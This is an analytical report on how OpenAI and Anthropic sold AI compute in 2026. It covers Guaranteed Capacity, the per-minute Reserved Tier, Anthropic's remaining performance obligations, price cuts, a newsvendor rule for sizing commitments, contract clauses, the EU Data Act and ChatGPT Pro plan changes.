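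The table also leaves out growth among the customers who stay, which can matter far more. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier, as a group and counting those who had left, were spending roughly nine times as much. Most of them were free to leave at any time. When demand grows this fast, a provider has little need for commitments to keep its revenue up.

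OpenAI risks losing many customers at once. Companies that signed three-year contracts during the shortage of summer 2026 will all decide whether to renew in summer 2029. If capacity is plentiful by then, they will have little reason to pay for guaranteed access, but OpenAI will still owe Oracle about three years of rent. An average retention rate measured during a shortage is a poor guide to how many would stay.

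Customer commitments would also have to become very common to cover OpenAI's bills. Its contract with Oracle alone averages $60 billion a year, which equals the payments of 5,000 customers at $12 million each.

OpenAI may be able to cancel or delay some of the compute it has contracted to buy, which would reduce the renewal risk. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed compute contracts at $730 billion, and most of that value is in contracts with no published cancellation terms.

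### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for committed customer revenue by early December 2026, and press reports on its investor documents don't seem to include one. According to AIStockWire, OpenAI had made no public filing by mid-November. Its confidential June filing probably contains the number, because US companies normally report remaining performance obligations (RPO) in their accounts, but the public may not see it until 2027. PitchBook reports that OpenAI's advisers offered a choice between listing in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027, and that Altman rejected a lower valuation.

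Anthropic has disclosed its figure because it is further along in going public. Its RPO was $10.8 billion at the end of June and $13.8 billion at the end of September, according to Sacra, which draws on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
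| RPO at the end of the quarter | $10.8 billion | $13.8 billion |
| RPO in months of revenue at that rate | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to move business customers to non-cancellable, multi-year contracts that offer cheaper tokens in return for minimum spending, much like Guaranteed Capacity. But Anthropic's contracted revenue grew by 28% in the third quarter, while its sales grew by 47%. Either new commitments couldn't keep up with pay-as-you-go usage, or customers were using up their commitments quickly. The contracted revenue figure, known as remaining performance obligations (RPO), may also exclude contracts of a year or less, as US accounting rules allow.

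An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", and the filing supports this. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases from its own suppliers, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year of September. Even if customers used all $13.8 billion of their commitments in that year, that would cover only about a fifth of the payments due. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

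A fairer comparison uses only contracts that neither side can easily cancel. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's supply contracts as non-cancellable, or $32 for every dollar of RPO, although Anthropic can end some of them if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement.

Anthropic has been able to operate this way because its customers keep buying without a contract. But its costs are rising quickly, and it returned to an operating loss in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

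If OpenAI had as much RPO relative to its sales as Anthropic, it would have about $8 billion, equal to about 225 unused contracts of $36 million each. That would be just over 1% of the roughly $665 billion of purchase commitments OpenAI had in March. The $8 billion is only an illustration. The actual figure could be much higher because of Guaranteed Capacity, or lower if large customers mostly chose one-year terms.

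A public filing from OpenAI would help show whether committed customers pay up front or as they go. If RPO had risen by $5 billion since the launch and deferred revenue had barely changed, most would be paying as they go. If both had risen by similar amounts, many would have paid up front, and Zitron's question about how OpenAI calculates its run rate would matter much more.

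## July 2026: Reserved Tier and capacity priced in dollars per minute

Within about ten weeks of launching Guaranteed Capacity, OpenAI was also selling capacity by the minute. A Reserved Tier customer picks one model and an amount, such as $2 a minute, and OpenAI promises to have room for that much usage every minute, including at peak demand. Only enterprise customers can buy it, and only through OpenAI's sales team.

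Reserved Tier most likely went on sale between 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and 30 July, when it renamed its faster service from Priority processing to Fast mode. An early version of the OpenAI product page uses GPT-5.6 as its example but still refers to Priority processing. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a launch date, and its changelog for July and early August has no entry for Reserved Tier.

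The product description gives no price, minimum term or SLA. Scale Tier's 30-day minimum and 99.9% uptime may not apply to Reserved Tier. The "$2 a minute" figure measures how much usage a reservation covers, and the customer could pay more or less than that. The calculations below use face value as the price of a reservation unless they include a discount.

### What a reserved dollar covers

OpenAI deducts usage from the reservation at list price and bills usage above the reservation as overage. In its example, a customer who reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75 has $0.75 of overage.

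The customer can use the reservation for standard and Fast mode requests, for short and long prompts, and in any region where OpenAI offers the model. These choices affect how many tokens the reservation covers. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol. Fast mode cost twice as much, and processing in a chosen region added 10%. Cached input cost a tenth of the normal price.

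The table applies these prices to the lunch-ordering company's requests, each with 8,000 input and 400 output tokens. It assumes that OpenAI deducts each request at the list price for the chosen service.

| Type of request | List price per request | Requests covered by $2 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.0 cents | 100 |
| Standard, in a chosen region | 2.2 cents | 90 |
| Fast mode | 4.0 cents | 50 |
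| Standard, with 7,000 input tokens read from the cache | 0.74 cents | 270 |

The company can mix these requests within a minute. For example, 60 standard requests and 20 in Fast mode together use exactly $2.00. With Scale Tier, it would need separate budgets because Fast mode requests don't count against Scale Tier units, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*.

Reserving capacity for Fast mode requests doesn't necessarily guarantee their speed. OpenAI offers no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode, so a customer with reserved capacity could have no remedy if its requests ran slowly. OpenAI has also introduced Ultrafast, a faster service for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but doesn't list it among the services a reservation covers.

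Batch and Flex requests can't use the reservation, but a customer with idle reserved capacity can send the same work as standard requests. Suppose the lunch company reserves $2 a minute and uses only $0.50 at night. In 200 minutes, it could process $300 worth of customer complaints (at list price) at no extra charge. Sending them through Batch would cost an extra $150.

OpenAI adds the reserved amount to the customer's rate limits. For the lunch company, which uses about 2% of its token limit, the increase is worth very little. If OpenAI converts dollars to tokens at the list price, a company already at the 40 million TPM limit would need to reserve $80 a minute, or about $42 million a year, to add another 40 million input tokens per minute on GPT-6 Sol.

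### Why OpenAI stopped selling token bundles

OpenAI says it uses dollars per minute to make it easy for customers to understand how much they need.

Scale Tier's separate input and output units for older models made this hard. On GPT-5, an input unit covered 25,000 TPM and an output unit 2,500 TPM, so the lunch company would have needed 32 input units and 16 output units at midday. If it then shortened its prompts from 8,000 to 6,000 tokens and its replies grew from 400 to 800, it would need 24 input units and 32 output units. Eight of its input units would be idle, and half of its output tokens would exceed the reservation.

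With a dollar reservation on GPT-6 Sol, the same change makes no difference:

- before: 8,000 × $2 per million + 400 × $10 per million = 2 cents
- after: 6,000 × $2 per million + 800 × $10 per million = 2 cents

The combined units for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had already solved most of this problem, because OpenAI weighted tokens by price, which is nearly the same as counting dollars. For instance, a GPT-5.5 unit of 50,000 TPM covered 25 cents' worth of input tokens a minute at list price.

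But prices then became more complicated. From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price for tokens that it writes to the cache, according to OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. Earlier models had no such fee. OpenAI's September price list has four kinds of text token for each flagship model (input, cached input, cache writes and output), with different prices for short and long prompts and for standard service and Fast mode. That makes

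4 × 2 × 2 = 16 prices per model,

or 32 with the regional surcharge. A token bundle that covered all of this would need a weight for every combination. Scale Tier avoided part of the problem by excluding long prompts, which for GPT-5.4 meant those above 272,000 tokens.

Customers still have to forecast their spending, and long prompts can make that difficult. A 300,000-token prompt costs $1.20 at GPT-6 Sol's long-context rate, which is 60% of one minute of a $2-per-minute reservation. The number of tokens a reservation covers also changes whenever OpenAI changes its list prices, unless the contract fixes the prices.

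### The cost of an uneven load

Unused reserved capacity expires every minute, so a customer can't carry it over from a quiet minute to a busy one. A customer whose usage alternates between $1 and $3 a minute pays an average of $2 a minute on pay-as-you-go. If it reserves $2 a minute, it pays $2 in the quiet minute and $3 in the busy one (the reservation plus $1 of overage), an average of $2.50.

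To break even, it needs a discount *d* on the reservation such that

$2 × (1 − *d*) + $0.50 = $2,

where $0.50 is the average overage. The answer is 25%, which is also the share of the reservation that the customer leaves unused. This holds for any pattern of usage, provided that the customer pays list price for everything else: **the break-even discount equals the unused share of the reservation**.

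| Reserved per minute | Average cost without a discount | Discount needed to break even | Share of busy-minute usage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.00 | 0% | 33% |
| $2 | $2.50 | 25% | 67% |
| $3 | $3.00 | 33% | 100% |

The lunch company, with its short midday peak, would need a 62.5% discount to reserve its full $2 a minute without paying more than it does now. A discount that large seems unlikely for a product that OpenAI sells as protection against shortages. Most buyers with a pronounced peak will therefore pay extra for the protection, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much a failed request costs their business.

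Even traffic that looks steady over an hour varies from minute to minute. If the lunch company averages 100 requests a minute and they arrive independently of one another (a Poisson distribution), a reservation for exactly 100 leaves about 4% unused. If another company's agents also use $2 a minute on average, but in four requests of 50 cents each, about 20% of a $2 reservation would go unused, and the company would pay overage equal to that unused amount. This assumes that OpenAI counts the whole cost of a request in one minute. Spreading the cost over the request's duration would reduce the waste.

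Existing discounts complicate the comparison. If a customer gets 10% off pay-as-you-go usage, it pays $1.80 for tokens with a list price of $2. If the discount didn't apply to reservations, the customer would pay 11% more for reserved usage, even if it used everything it reserved. According to OpenAI's product page, discounts can apply to Reserved Tier, but OpenAI measures usage at list price, so a buyer needs to compare what it will pay under each arrangement.

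### A minute or a year

An annual spending commitment handles uneven usage much better, because the customer can use the money at any time during the year. The customer that alternates between $1 and $3 a minute uses

$2 × 525,600 minutes = $1,051,200 a year.

If the customer commits to spending $1,051,200 over the year at list price, it uses the full amount and has no shortfall or overage. If it instead buys $2 a minute of Reserved Tier, it pays the same amount for the reservation plus $262,800 in overage. A business with a busy season also benefits from an annual commitment, since it can spend half of it in two months.

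Reserved Tier specifies exactly how much a customer can use in a given minute. OpenAI has published no such figure for Guaranteed Capacity, so how much customers with that annual commitment can use in a busy minute depends on the terms of their contract.

| | Reserved Tier | Guaranteed Capacity, as launched |
|---|---|---|
| Size of purchase | Dollars per minute | Annual spending commitment |
| Length | Not stated in the product description | 1 to 3 years |
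| What it covers | One model in the API | OpenAI's range of products |
| Amount available at peak | The reserved amount | No published formula |
| Money not used in a quiet minute | Lost | Available later in the commitment period |

A customer might want both an annual commitment for its total spending and a reservation for the service that must not fail. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says that all processing modes count towards a customer's annual enterprise spending commitment. That should include Batch and Flex, which Reserved Tier excludes, but the FAQ doesn't specify whether the reservation fee counts too. If it does, a customer with a $3 million annual commitment could use about a third of it to reserve $2 a minute all year. Otherwise, the customer would pay for the reservation on top of the $3 million.

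### Is Guaranteed Capacity still on sale?

By November 2026, OpenAI had put its description of Reserved Tier at the web address that used to host the Guaranteed Capacity enquiry form. OpenAI doesn't mention Guaranteed Capacity there or say that Reserved Tier replaced it.

Reserved Tier is unlikely to be Guaranteed Capacity under a new name, because the terms are so different. A company that wants to commit money across ChatGPT, Codex and the API for three years can't do so by reserving throughput on one model. OpenAI may have replaced Guaranteed Capacity with Reserved Tier, or stopped taking enquiries because it had sold the whole allocation it was offering in May. It may also have only removed some public pages about capacity, while its sales staff still offer multi-year commitments.

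Another address on the same website partly supports the last explanation. In February, OpenAI advertised dedicated instances on its reserved capacity page. By November, it was showing the Reserved Tier description there as well. Dedicated machines and throughput on a model are different products, so OpenAI evidently sends visitors from an old page to Reserved Tier even when the products differ.

OpenAI's other pages are also an unreliable guide to what it sells. In November, its Fast mode FAQ still recommended Scale Tier and didn't mention Reserved Tier, even though OpenAI directs customers to Scale Tier only for models released before GPT-5.6. The FAQ does show that some customers still had annual spending commitments, but enterprise customers can make these without joining Guaranteed Capacity.

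OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it ended, renamed or merged the programme, so it is unknown whether a new customer could still join in December 2026. The shortest term was one year, so even the earliest contracts should run until at least May 2027.

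## July to November 2026: price cuts and how large a commitment a buyer should make

OpenAI repeatedly lowered its model prices between the end of July and the middle of November 2026. A company that had signed up for Guaranteed Capacity in May still owed the same amount, but each dollar now bought more tokens. This helped the company only if it had a use for the extra tokens.

### The price cuts

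OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July in three versions, Sol (the strongest), Terra (the middle one) and Luna (the smallest). On 30 July it cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. These cuts came three weeks after the launch, while such cuts often take months, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). On 21 August OpenAI cut Sol's price by 20% for input and a third for output. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this as promotional pricing that would last until at least 21 November.

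A month later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price, so the promotion hardly mattered. A spokesperson called the new rates permanent (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

The last column below gives the cost of one of the lunch-ordering company's requests. The earlier prices of Terra and Luna come from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

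| Price from | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One lunch request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 (was $1.00) | $1.20 (was $6.00) | 0.21 cents |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 (was $2.50) | $12.00 (was $15.00) | 2.1 cents |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 (was $5.00) | $20.00 (was $30.00) | 4.0 cents |
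| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | 10.0 cents |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 2.0 cents |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.1 cents |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | 8.0 cents |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 2.0 cents |

OpenAI's best model became more expensive over the same months. GPT-6 Astra, its strongest in September, cost twice as much for input as GPT-5.5 had in May. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model's price matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Even after the November cut, a lunch request cost 54% more on Astra than it had on GPT-5.5.

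But fewer customers needed the best model. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, at the same input and output prices. The testing company Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.1 Sol one point below GPT-6 Astra on its index, at less than a quarter of the cost per task, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT-6.1 Sol delivers near-flagship intelligence at a quarter of the cost* (2026).

Prices for faster service followed the same pattern. The table compares the July price of Priority processing for GPT-5.5, which had not changed by November, with OpenAI's Fast mode prices for the GPT-6.2 models.

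| Model | Fast input, per million tokens | Fast output, per million tokens | One lunch request | Minimum speed in the SLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $12.50 | $75.00 | 13 cents | 50 tokens per second |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | 4 cents | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $16.00 | $80.00 | 16 cents | None |

Fast requests on GPT-6.2 Sol cost less than standard requests on GPT-5.5 did. A company that had considered a commitment mainly to get steady service at midday could now use Fast mode during those hours and spend less than before, though Fast mode does not guarantee a speed.

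A customer's spending can also fall faster than token prices, because newer models often need fewer tokens for the same job. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. Its input and output prices were only 20% lower, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens and a 60% cut in the price of cached text.

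### Why OpenAI cut prices during a shortage

A company that is short of capacity normally has little reason to charge less. OpenAI's explanation was efficiency. In OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company credits GPT-5.6 Sol with rewriting some of the software that runs the models, which helped cut the cost of serving them by 20%, and with experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If these gains multiply, the cost per token falls by about

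1 − 0.80 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 30%.

That could pay for Terra's 20% cut but not for Luna's 80%. OpenAI mentions other improvements without giving figures, so efficiency may explain more of Luna's cut, but competition very likely mattered too. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) attributes the August cut to pressure from Anthropic and Chinese developers. Franzen points out that GPT-6 Sol cost the same as Claude Sonnet 5, whose introductory price Anthropic had made permanent in August.

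If prices fall because the same chips produce more tokens, capacity becomes less scarce and a guarantee is worth less. If they fall only because OpenAI lowers its margin, the shortage remains, and lower prices may make it worse by attracting more usage. In both cases, a commitment in dollars becomes harder to use up because each token costs less.

Suppose the lunch company had signed a one-year commitment on 19 May for everything it expected to use on GPT-5.5. At list price, its 54,000 requests a day cost $2,808, or $1,024,920 a year. It moves to GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, after 126 days, and from then on uses only $1,080 a day:

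126 × $2,808 + 239 × $1,080 = $611,928.

The company leaves about 40% of its commitment unused. With an assumed 20% discount, it pays $819,936 for tokens that would have cost $611,928 without a contract. If it had moved to Astra instead, it would have used up the commitment in February 2027. A buyer choosing a commitment in May could not have known which of these models it would want by autumn, or therefore how much demand it would have.

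### A rule for sizing a commitment

Let *D* be the value, at list price, of everything the buyer will want to use in a year, and let *C* be the part of it that the commitment covers. With a discount *d*, the buyer pays (1 − *d*) × *C* whether or not it uses the tokens. If it pays list price for overage, its expected cost is

(1 − *d*) × *C* + the expected value of usage above *C*.

Each additional dollar of coverage costs the buyer 1 − *d* dollars regardless of demand, but saves a dollar of overage only if demand exceeds *C*. The buyer should therefore add coverage until the probability that demand exceeds *C* falls to 1 − *d*. With a 20% discount, the buyer should cover an amount that demand has an 80% chance of exceeding.

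Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to buy and can't return the unsold ones. The same rule works for Reserved Tier if *D* is demand in a minute instead of a year, because unused capacity there expires every minute.

A hypothetical buyer gets a 20% discount and estimates a 25% chance that its yearly demand at list price will be $6 million, a 50% chance that it will be $10 million and a 25% chance that it will be $16 million. Costs are in millions of dollars.

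| Demand | Chance | No commitment | $6 million covered | $10 million covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25% | 6.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 25% | 16.0 | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| **Expected cost** | | **10.5** | **9.3** | **9.5** |

The buyer is certain to use the first $6 million, so covering it saves $1.2 million. Each dollar of coverage between $6 million and $10 million costs 80 cents and has a 75% chance of replacing a dollar of overage, so the buyer loses an average of five cents on each. Over that $4 million of coverage, the larger commitment costs an average of $200,000 more.

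That is a small difference, and it depends on the buyer's guess about its own demand. If the chance of low demand were 15% instead of 25%, the larger commitment would be better. A buyer unsure whether the chance is above or below 20% won't lose much with either commitment, at least while prices stay the same.

The rule changes if the buyer also gets the discount on overage. Extra coverage then saves nothing, because the buyer pays 80 cents per dollar of usage with or without it. The expected cost falls to $8.4 million with $6 million covered. It is $9.2 million with $10 million covered, because the buyer still pays for $10 million worth of tokens in a year when it needs only $6 million.

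In that case, the buyer should commit only as much as it needs to qualify for the discount. OpenAI gives larger discounts for larger annual commitments, but the discount on the $10 million commitment would have to rise from 20% to about 27% before that option matched the smaller commitment. OpenAI hasn't published overage terms for Guaranteed Capacity, but it bills Reserved Tier customers for overage at its normal pay-as-you-go rates, so list price is a reasonable starting assumption.

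### What scarcity adds

So far, the buyer can always get more tokens if it pays for them. During a shortage, OpenAI may refuse some of the requests that the commitment doesn't cover. Let *s* be the chance that it refuses a dollar of uncovered usage, and let *L* be what a refusal costs the buyer beyond the price of the tokens. An uncovered dollar then costs the buyer a dollar if OpenAI serves the request and 1 + *L* dollars in lost value if it doesn't. The average is

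(1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × (1 + *L*) = 1 + *sL*.

Coverage now replaces something more expensive than before, and the threshold falls to

(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 + *sL*).

If OpenAI refuses 10% of uncovered usage and each dollar of refused usage costs the buyer an extra dollar, the threshold is 0.8 ÷ 1.1, or about 73%. The chance that demand exceeds $6 million is 75%, so the buyer should now cover $10 million. The expected cost with that commitment is $9.65 million, compared with $9.75 million for the smaller commitment and $11.55 million for none.

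For this buyer, the larger commitment is better when *sL* is above roughly 6.7%. If the lunch company earns 50 cents per order (an assumed fee) and one refused two-cent request loses the order, *L* is 24, and a refusal rate of 0.3% is enough to justify the larger commitment. But refusals cost almost nothing when the company is sorting complaints overnight. Only requests that fail for good should count towards *s*, because the customer still orders lunch if the software retries successfully two seconds after an error.

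This calculation also assumes that OpenAI serves every request the commitment covers. If it refused 4% of those as well, and credited the buyer for them, the threshold would rise to about 76% and the smaller commitment would again be the better choice. A buyer could measure *s* by logging its failed requests, but it can't measure how often OpenAI refuses requests from committed customers before signing up as one.

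### What a price cut does

Suppose list prices halve and the buyer uses the same number of tokens. Its possible demand falls to $3 million, $5 million or $8 million, but the payment for its commitment stays the same. Ignoring refusals, its expected cost is $5.25 million with no commitment, $5.3 million with the smaller one and $8 million with the larger one.

The smaller commitment still roughly breaks even after a 50% price cut, while the larger one costs the buyer an extra $2.75 million. The larger commitment is therefore much riskier, although the two were almost equally good at the original prices. Even with the scarcity assumptions above, which favour the larger commitment by $100,000, it is the better choice only if the chance of prices halving is below about 4%.

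A buyer in May 2026 would have had trouble justifying such a low estimate. By late September, the lunch company could have cut its cost per request by 62% by moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Sol. That cut came four months into a commitment, so customers would have seen only about two thirds of its effect in the first year. Customers who always wanted the most capable model faced higher prices and were less likely to have a shortfall.

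Usage may also grow when tokens become cheaper. The table shows the expected cost, in millions of dollars, if prices halve and the number of tokens changes by different amounts.

| Growth in tokens | No commitment | $6 million covered | $10 million covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.25 | 5.30 | 8.00 |
| 60% | 8.40 | 7.50 | 8.70 |
| 100% | 10.50 | 9.30 | 9.50 |

It takes less than 2% growth for the smaller commitment to pay off, but about 69% for the larger one to match having no commitment.

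Growth of 69% was possible in 2026, since usage of OpenAI's coding agent had been growing by more than that every month in the spring. In OpenAI's July announcement, Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said that Luna made possible uses that Replit hadn't expected to build for a long time, though companies tend to choose favourable quotes for their announcements. But Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that rising bills were pushing companies to curb their usage and look for cheaper models. A company that has tried AI in only one department could realistically double its usage within a year, but one that already runs AI on every order or document it handles may have little room to expand.

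A longer commitment makes the forecast harder. Suppose a company uses $10 million worth of tokens in its first year, prices halve every year, and its token volume grows by 50% a year. At list price, its usage would cost $10 million, $7.5 million and $5.6 million over three years, or $23.1 million in total. If it committed to the first year's level for all three years at a 20% discount, it would pay $24 million. If it committed for only the first year at the same discount, it would pay $8 million for that year and $13.1 million at list price for the next two, or $21.1 million in total.

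Buyers should therefore commit to the usage they are almost certain to have even after a large price cut, and go beyond that only where failed requests are expensive. For the assumed buyer, that means a commitment of $6 million, well below its average demand of $10.5 million. Redress Compliance's *OpenAI agreement. Seven clauses to push back on* also advises buyers to base a minimum commitment on a conservative forecast. The firm sells contract advice to buyers, so it benefits from making OpenAI's standard terms look dangerous, but the arithmetic supports its advice on this point.

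### Clauses that reduce the risk

A good contract can make a larger commitment safe, mainly through its terms for unused money. Rollover lets the buyer carry its balance into the next year. If the assumed buyer covers $10 million and needs only $6 million, it has $4 million worth of tokens left, for which it paid $3.2 million. This happens a quarter of the time, so rollover saves $0.8 million on average if the buyer can use the balance later. That lowers the expected cost of the larger commitment from $9.5 million to $8.7 million, making it the better choice even without a shortage.

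Rollover helps less after a lasting price cut. If prices halve, the larger commitment leaves an average unused balance of $4.75 million at year-end, nearly as much as the buyer uses in a year. If the contract requires a new commitment of the same size to keep that balance, the buyer only postpones its loss.

Some forms of price protection would have hurt buyers in 2026. A customer that had negotiated a fixed price 20% below the July list price of GPT-5.6 Sol would have paid $4 for input and $24 for output, while from 21 August anyone could pay $4 and $20. A percentage off the current list price avoids this problem but leaves the buyer exposed to increases. Google, for instance, plans to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, according to Franzen's comparison of prices. The safest clause gives the buyer the lower of the fixed price and the discounted list price. Redress Compliance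 also recommends a written cap on price increases at renewal.

None of this reduces the amount the buyer has promised to spend. To reduce it, the buyer needs the right to lower its commitment when prices fall. If the assumed buyer could halve its $10 million of coverage after prices halved, its expected cost would be $4.75 million instead of $8 million. OpenAI delivered most of its savings through new models, and GPT-5.5 in Fast mode still had its July price in November. A clause that compared GPT-5.5's price with its own earlier price would therefore not have lowered the buyer's commitment, so the contract should refer to the cheapest model that does the buyer's work equally well. OpenAI would probably resist this, because it wants commitments to keep its revenue steady when prices fall.

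The right to switch models is easier to agree on. The launch terms let customers use several model families, and the contract should extend that right to future models, including the most expensive ones. A buyer also needs time to test a replacement before OpenAI retires the model it depends on. Redress Compliance recommends a clause requiring advance notice and a migration period. GPT-6.1 Sol arrived a week after its predecessor. At that pace, a company that spends two months testing each model would fall several versions behind.

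The usual remedy for missed targets is a credit. OpenAI gives a Scale Tier customer "the greater of the two SLA amounts" for the month, so a customer whose service was both slow and unavailable presumably gets only one credit. Since a credit doesn't cover *L*, a buyer with a high *L* gains more from the right to end the contract after repeated failures, so that it can spend its budget on another supplier. Redress Compliance advises writing a guaranteed number of tokens or requests per minute into the contract. Without that number, the buyer would struggle to prove that OpenAI had failed to deliver.

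### Can European customers leave early?

Customers in the European Union may have a legal right to leave a contract early, whatever its terms say. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's Data Act has given users of cloud services a right to switch providers since 12 September 2025, under both new and existing contracts. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, says a customer can end a fixed-term contract early without giving a reason. Deloitte Legal adds that the notice period can't exceed two months and that a transition period, usually 30 days, follows.

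These rules may not apply to access to an AI model. According to another article on Mondaq, the Act covers any "data processing service", defined as on-demand network access to a shared pool of scalable computing resources that a provider can supply and release quickly, with little effort. Guaranteed Capacity fits most of this definition well, because customers reach OpenAI's shared machines over a network and use more or less of them from minute to minute. OpenAI could argue that its customers buy a model's answers and never control the computing resources behind them. That argument seems weak, because the Act also covers software that a provider runs for its customers, who don't control the machines either. No published ruling seems to settle the question for AI models.

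Even if the Act applies, leaving may be expensive. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge customers for switching, but Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, explains that early termination penalties are separate. The Act's recitals, which Hannes Snellman reproduces, allow "proportionate" penalties for ending a fixed-term contract. The European Commission's standard contract clauses don't include a method for calculating them. Taylor Wessing asks whether a provider could recover "unrealised committed spend", which for a Guaranteed Capacity customer would be the part of its commitment it hadn't spent when it left.

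Suppose the buyer commits to three years of usage worth $10 million a year at list price and pays $8 million a year. It gives notice after twelve months and leaves after fifteen, having paid $10 million for usage worth $12.5 million at list price. The penalty for leaving would be $2.5 million if OpenAI could only take back the discount, but $14 million if it could demand the rest of the commitment, in which case the buyer would gain nothing by leaving.

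Taking back the discount seems easier to justify than a larger penalty. OpenAI would receive what it would have earned from the same customer without a commitment, and in a shortage it could quickly sell the released capacity to someone else. DLA Piper (2025) describes the argument for larger penalties, which is that a provider has a legitimate interest in recovering its initial costs for a customer and sometimes needs a fixed term or a fixed quantity of computing power to do so. OpenAI does rent capacity years ahead, partly because customers have signed such contracts. But customers share the machines, so it would be hard to show how much of that cost belongs to one of them. The argument would be stronger in 2029 if OpenAI then had idle capacity that it couldn't resell.

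The Act also requires providers to tell customers about early termination penalties and, where applicable, to publish this information on their websites or somewhere equally accessible, according to the text of Article 29 reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. OpenAI's launch page for Guaranteed Capacity mentions no penalties. A European buyer should ask for the penalty formula before signing and have it written into the contract, since a dispute over whether a penalty is proportionate could easily last longer than the commitment.

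## September to December 2026: shortages, discount caps and offers without commitments

On 10 September 2026, less than four months after Altman forecast a lasting shortage, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, which includes 20 times as much usage as the cheaper Plus plan. Existing subscribers kept their plans. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, and Thibault Sottiaux, its head of product, had called demand for the model "unprecedented" the day before the pause. He said the $200 plan put the most strain on the company's systems (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*).

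### A pause, a dearer plan and a reversal

OpenAI changed the terms of the $200 plan several times over the next seven weeks.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 10 September | OpenAI pauses new sign-ups and upgrades to the $200 plan |
| 29 September | It launches a $500 plan and announces that existing $200 subscribers will get about half as much usage from 30 October |
| 30 September | Date it gave for reopening the $200 plan, with the smaller allowance for new subscribers |
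| 30 October | It cancels the reduction and doubles the allowances of the $100 and $500 plans |

In an October copy of *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, OpenAI attributed the smaller allowance to its "increasingly efficient models". Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*, reports that Sottiaux put the new allowance at roughly half the old one at API prices. Suppose the old allowance was worth $2,000 a month and the new one $1,000. The old allowance covered 500 million input tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's August price of $4 per million, and the new one covered the same number at GPT-6 Sol's price of $2. But Astra still cost $10 per million, so a subscriber who used only Astra went from 200 million tokens to 100 million. The reduction therefore mainly affected Astra users, whose usage had caused the shortage.

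Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, treated the new plans as a sign of scarce compute in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (2026). The $500 plan supports this view because it rations speed as well as volume. It includes Ultrafast, which uses a subscriber's allowance at eight times the standard rate on Astra.

OpenAI reversed the reduction after subscribers complained. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, says the change doubled the limits for all three Pro plans and for Business Premium, a plan for companies. But according to the November version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, it only restored the old limit for the $200 plan. The shortage may have eased by the end of October, or OpenAI may have decided that losing subscribers would cost more than the extra usage.

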